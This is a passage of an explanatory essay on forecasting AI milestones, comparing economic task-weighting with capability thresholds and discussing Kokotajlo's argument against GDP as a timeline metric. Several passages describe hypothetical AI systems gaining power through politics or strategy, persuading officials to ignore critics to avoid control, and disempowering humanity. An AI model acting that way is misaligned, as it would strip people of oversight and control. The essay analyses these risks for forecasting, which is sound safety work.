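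This objection is stronger for medicine than for AI research, which people do mostly on computers. Erdil and Barnett also used GPT-4.5 to classify research tasks, and AI agents have since become much better at long projects. Erdil and Barnett point out that earlier automation of programming didn't lead to an explosion of progress. But METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence that partial automation can already speed up AI research.

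How long the acceleration can last depends on computing power, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Erdil and Barnett cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, and spending were split equally between researchers and computing, then by the weak-link formula unlimited research labour would multiply research output by about five at most. That would rule out an unlimited explosion, but a fivefold speed-up could still bring later milestones forward by years. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

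Korinek and colleagues find an even smaller effect. In their extreme scenario, faster research raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. They explain that physical tasks still limit research. They also assume that AI doesn't change research's share of GDP, so a 32% larger economy pays for 32% more research. Because new ideas become harder to find, even a permanent increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10%, mostly after 2030.

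However, their model leaves out the effect of new ideas on AI itself, and they call their result "likely a lower bound". The speed of AI progress is an input to each scenario, so it must already include any help that AI gives to AI research. Their finding is about how much research in general adds to productivity by 2030, and it doesn't contradict Davidson's claim that automating AI research would make later AI milestones arrive sooner.

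Measuring how far AI has automated AI research also requires choosing weights. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. In a simple average, choosing which experiments to run would count for less than 2%, although it could limit progress far more than that weight suggests.

### Risks that depend on one capability

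Some risks depend on AI's most dangerous abilities rather than on how much work it can do. A serious cyberattack or biological attack might become possible once AI gains one new ability, yet an average over the economy would barely change. If AI could do everything that information security analysts and microbiologists do, the pay-weighted share of work it can do would rise by only 0.25 percentage points, and most of that work is harmless or protective. The tasks in an attack may have no weight, since neither O\*NET nor the official wage survey has an occupation for criminals.

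Forecasters can choose between three rules for turning the dates of separate tasks into one date.

| Rule | Date it gives | Concern it suits | Effect of adding a task to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | When the weighted share reaches a threshold | Job loss, labour income, small gains in output | Changes the share by no more than the task's weight |
| Weakest task | When AI can do the last task | Complete replacement of people | Makes the date later or leaves it unchanged |
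| Strongest task | When AI first gains any dangerous ability | Serious misuse | Makes the date earlier or leaves it unchanged |

The strongest-task rule is too simple if an attack takes several steps. Suppose there are two ways to cause a certain harm. One needs three abilities, which AI gains in years 2, 3 and 6. The other needs two, which it gains in years 1 and 5. AI working alone becomes dangerous in year 5, when it first has every ability that one of the methods needs. But if a skilled person can already do the step that AI learns in year 5, the danger begins in year 1. A forecast of misuse therefore has to include what people can do themselves, which is missing from any list of AI's abilities.

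AI companies apply something like the strongest-task rule when they set capability thresholds. Each threshold covers one ability, and the company is meant to strengthen its safeguards once a model may have that ability, whatever else the model can do. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is a current example, and some companies set similar thresholds for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Thresholds avoid arguments about economic weights, but someone still has to decide what counts as evidence that a model has crossed one, as the differing assessments by METR and Anthropic showed.

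Davidson's framework can estimate when AI could add $10 trillion a year to GDP or automate 30% of R&D. He acknowledges that it can't directly predict when AI will be superhuman at persuasion or deception, or when it will understand its own situation, though he thinks these abilities may well develop alongside the ones he can model. He believes that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently if that were its goal. His date for full automation is therefore better evidence of a time by which that danger will exist than of when it will begin.

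### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo (2020) makes the best-known argument against economic milestones in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that forecasters concerned about catastrophe should try to predict the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come well before a disaster, for instance when a company deploys a dangerous system that nobody can later remove.

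Advances in AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different abilities and may follow those abilities after different delays. Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why. He thinks the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates to about 9% a year or more, though he accepts that it could come years afterward.

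Cost is one reason the dates could differ. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. That is about 300 times the mean US hourly wage of $33.54, so hardly any employer would use it to replace workers, and an average based on profitable automation would stay near zero. But a full year of nonstop thought (8,760 hours) would cost $88 million, which a government or a large company could afford. If the system were good at politics or strategy, it could gain power without having much effect on GDP.

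Another reason is that economic growth could lag behind AI's capabilities. Speeding up the world economy would take new factories, products and robots, while an AI that wanted to avoid control might only have to persuade officials to ignore a small group of critics. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* adds that governments might prevent AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine. AI could then be very capable without making everyone rich.

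Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison. The example shows that a large shift in power can come before fast growth, but not how often this happens or whether AI would follow the same pattern.

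#### Objections and replies

Another version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, answers several objections, including that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo thinks choosing the right thing to measure matters more than defining it precisely. He agrees that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better indicator than GDP. Investors can respond to a new ability before it affects output, although share prices also reflect interest rates, competition and expected profits.

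A harder objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so useful applications should come first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth would require AI to automate an unusually large share of tasks, perhaps 30%, and that those tasks might already include enough to cause a point of no return.

The table shows what this reply depends on. It gives the chance that AI can complete at least one of several separate routes to catastrophe if it has automated a random 30% of tasks.

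| Tasks needed for each route | 1 route | 3 routes | 10 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| Three | 3% | 8% | 24% |

Kokotajlo's reply is convincing if there are many routes and each needs only one ability, but much less so if each needs several. The same advance often helps with all the steps of a route, so real tasks aren't independent, which would raise the figures in the second row. But growth might accelerate before AI reaches 30% of tasks. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, growth is 5.4% a year when AI has automated 9% of all work, and 15.4% when it has automated 27%.

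Matthew Barnett offered further support in a comment on the original post, citing research by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. They found that major technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can reduce output at first, because businesses have to reorganise before they benefit. Such a delay would make GDP a late indicator of AI's abilities, even if AI eventually caused very fast growth.

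The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagrees. According to Kokotajlo's later review of the post, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He argued that companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so they could deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a much better one arrives. Christiano also objected to the colonial example, and Kokotajlo said he took that objection seriously.

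Since 2020, AI's abilities have improved greatly while its effects on the labour market have stayed small. This fits Kokotajlo's claim that economic data lag, but it doesn't settle his disagreement with Christiano, which is about the order of two events that haven't happened yet.

### The case for economic weights

Economic weights have advantages even for people mainly concerned with safety. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 1.1 million workplaces and publishes employment and pay for about 830 occupations, so forecasters who disagree about AI can start from the same figures and check each other's arithmetic. No comparable survey measures how much deception or biological knowledge contributes to the chance of a catastrophe.

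Economic weights are also harder to tailor to a conclusion. Adding a task with 0.1% of the weight changes the total by at most 0.1 percentage points, or about a week of progress at 5 points a year. With the strongest-task rule, one extra task can bring the forecast forward by years, and an alarmed forecaster can always propose another dangerous ability. A sceptic can delay the forecast under the weakest-task rule by finding one more thing that AI can't do. Economic weights still leave some freedom, because the forecaster chooses the base year, the list of tasks and whether to use hours or pay. Choosing a dangerous ability before testing for it would limit bias in the strongest-task rule.

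Economic weights also track how widely people could deploy AI, which matters for risks that grow with use. A model with a hidden flaw can do more damage if it handles payments, hospital records and power grids than if only a few researchers use it. For these risks, the share should measure actual use and count critical services separately, since the workers who run them may earn only a small part of total wages.

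Wide deployment could also change how governments respond. Erdil and Barnett expect waves of automation to displace many workers and change public opinion before AI transforms science or the economy. If they are right, milestones weighted by employment would help predict when voters start to demand action. Kokotajlo also counts public concern among the things that matter most before a point of no return. But an AI that costs $10,000 an hour would put few people out of work, so the public would get little warning from the job market.
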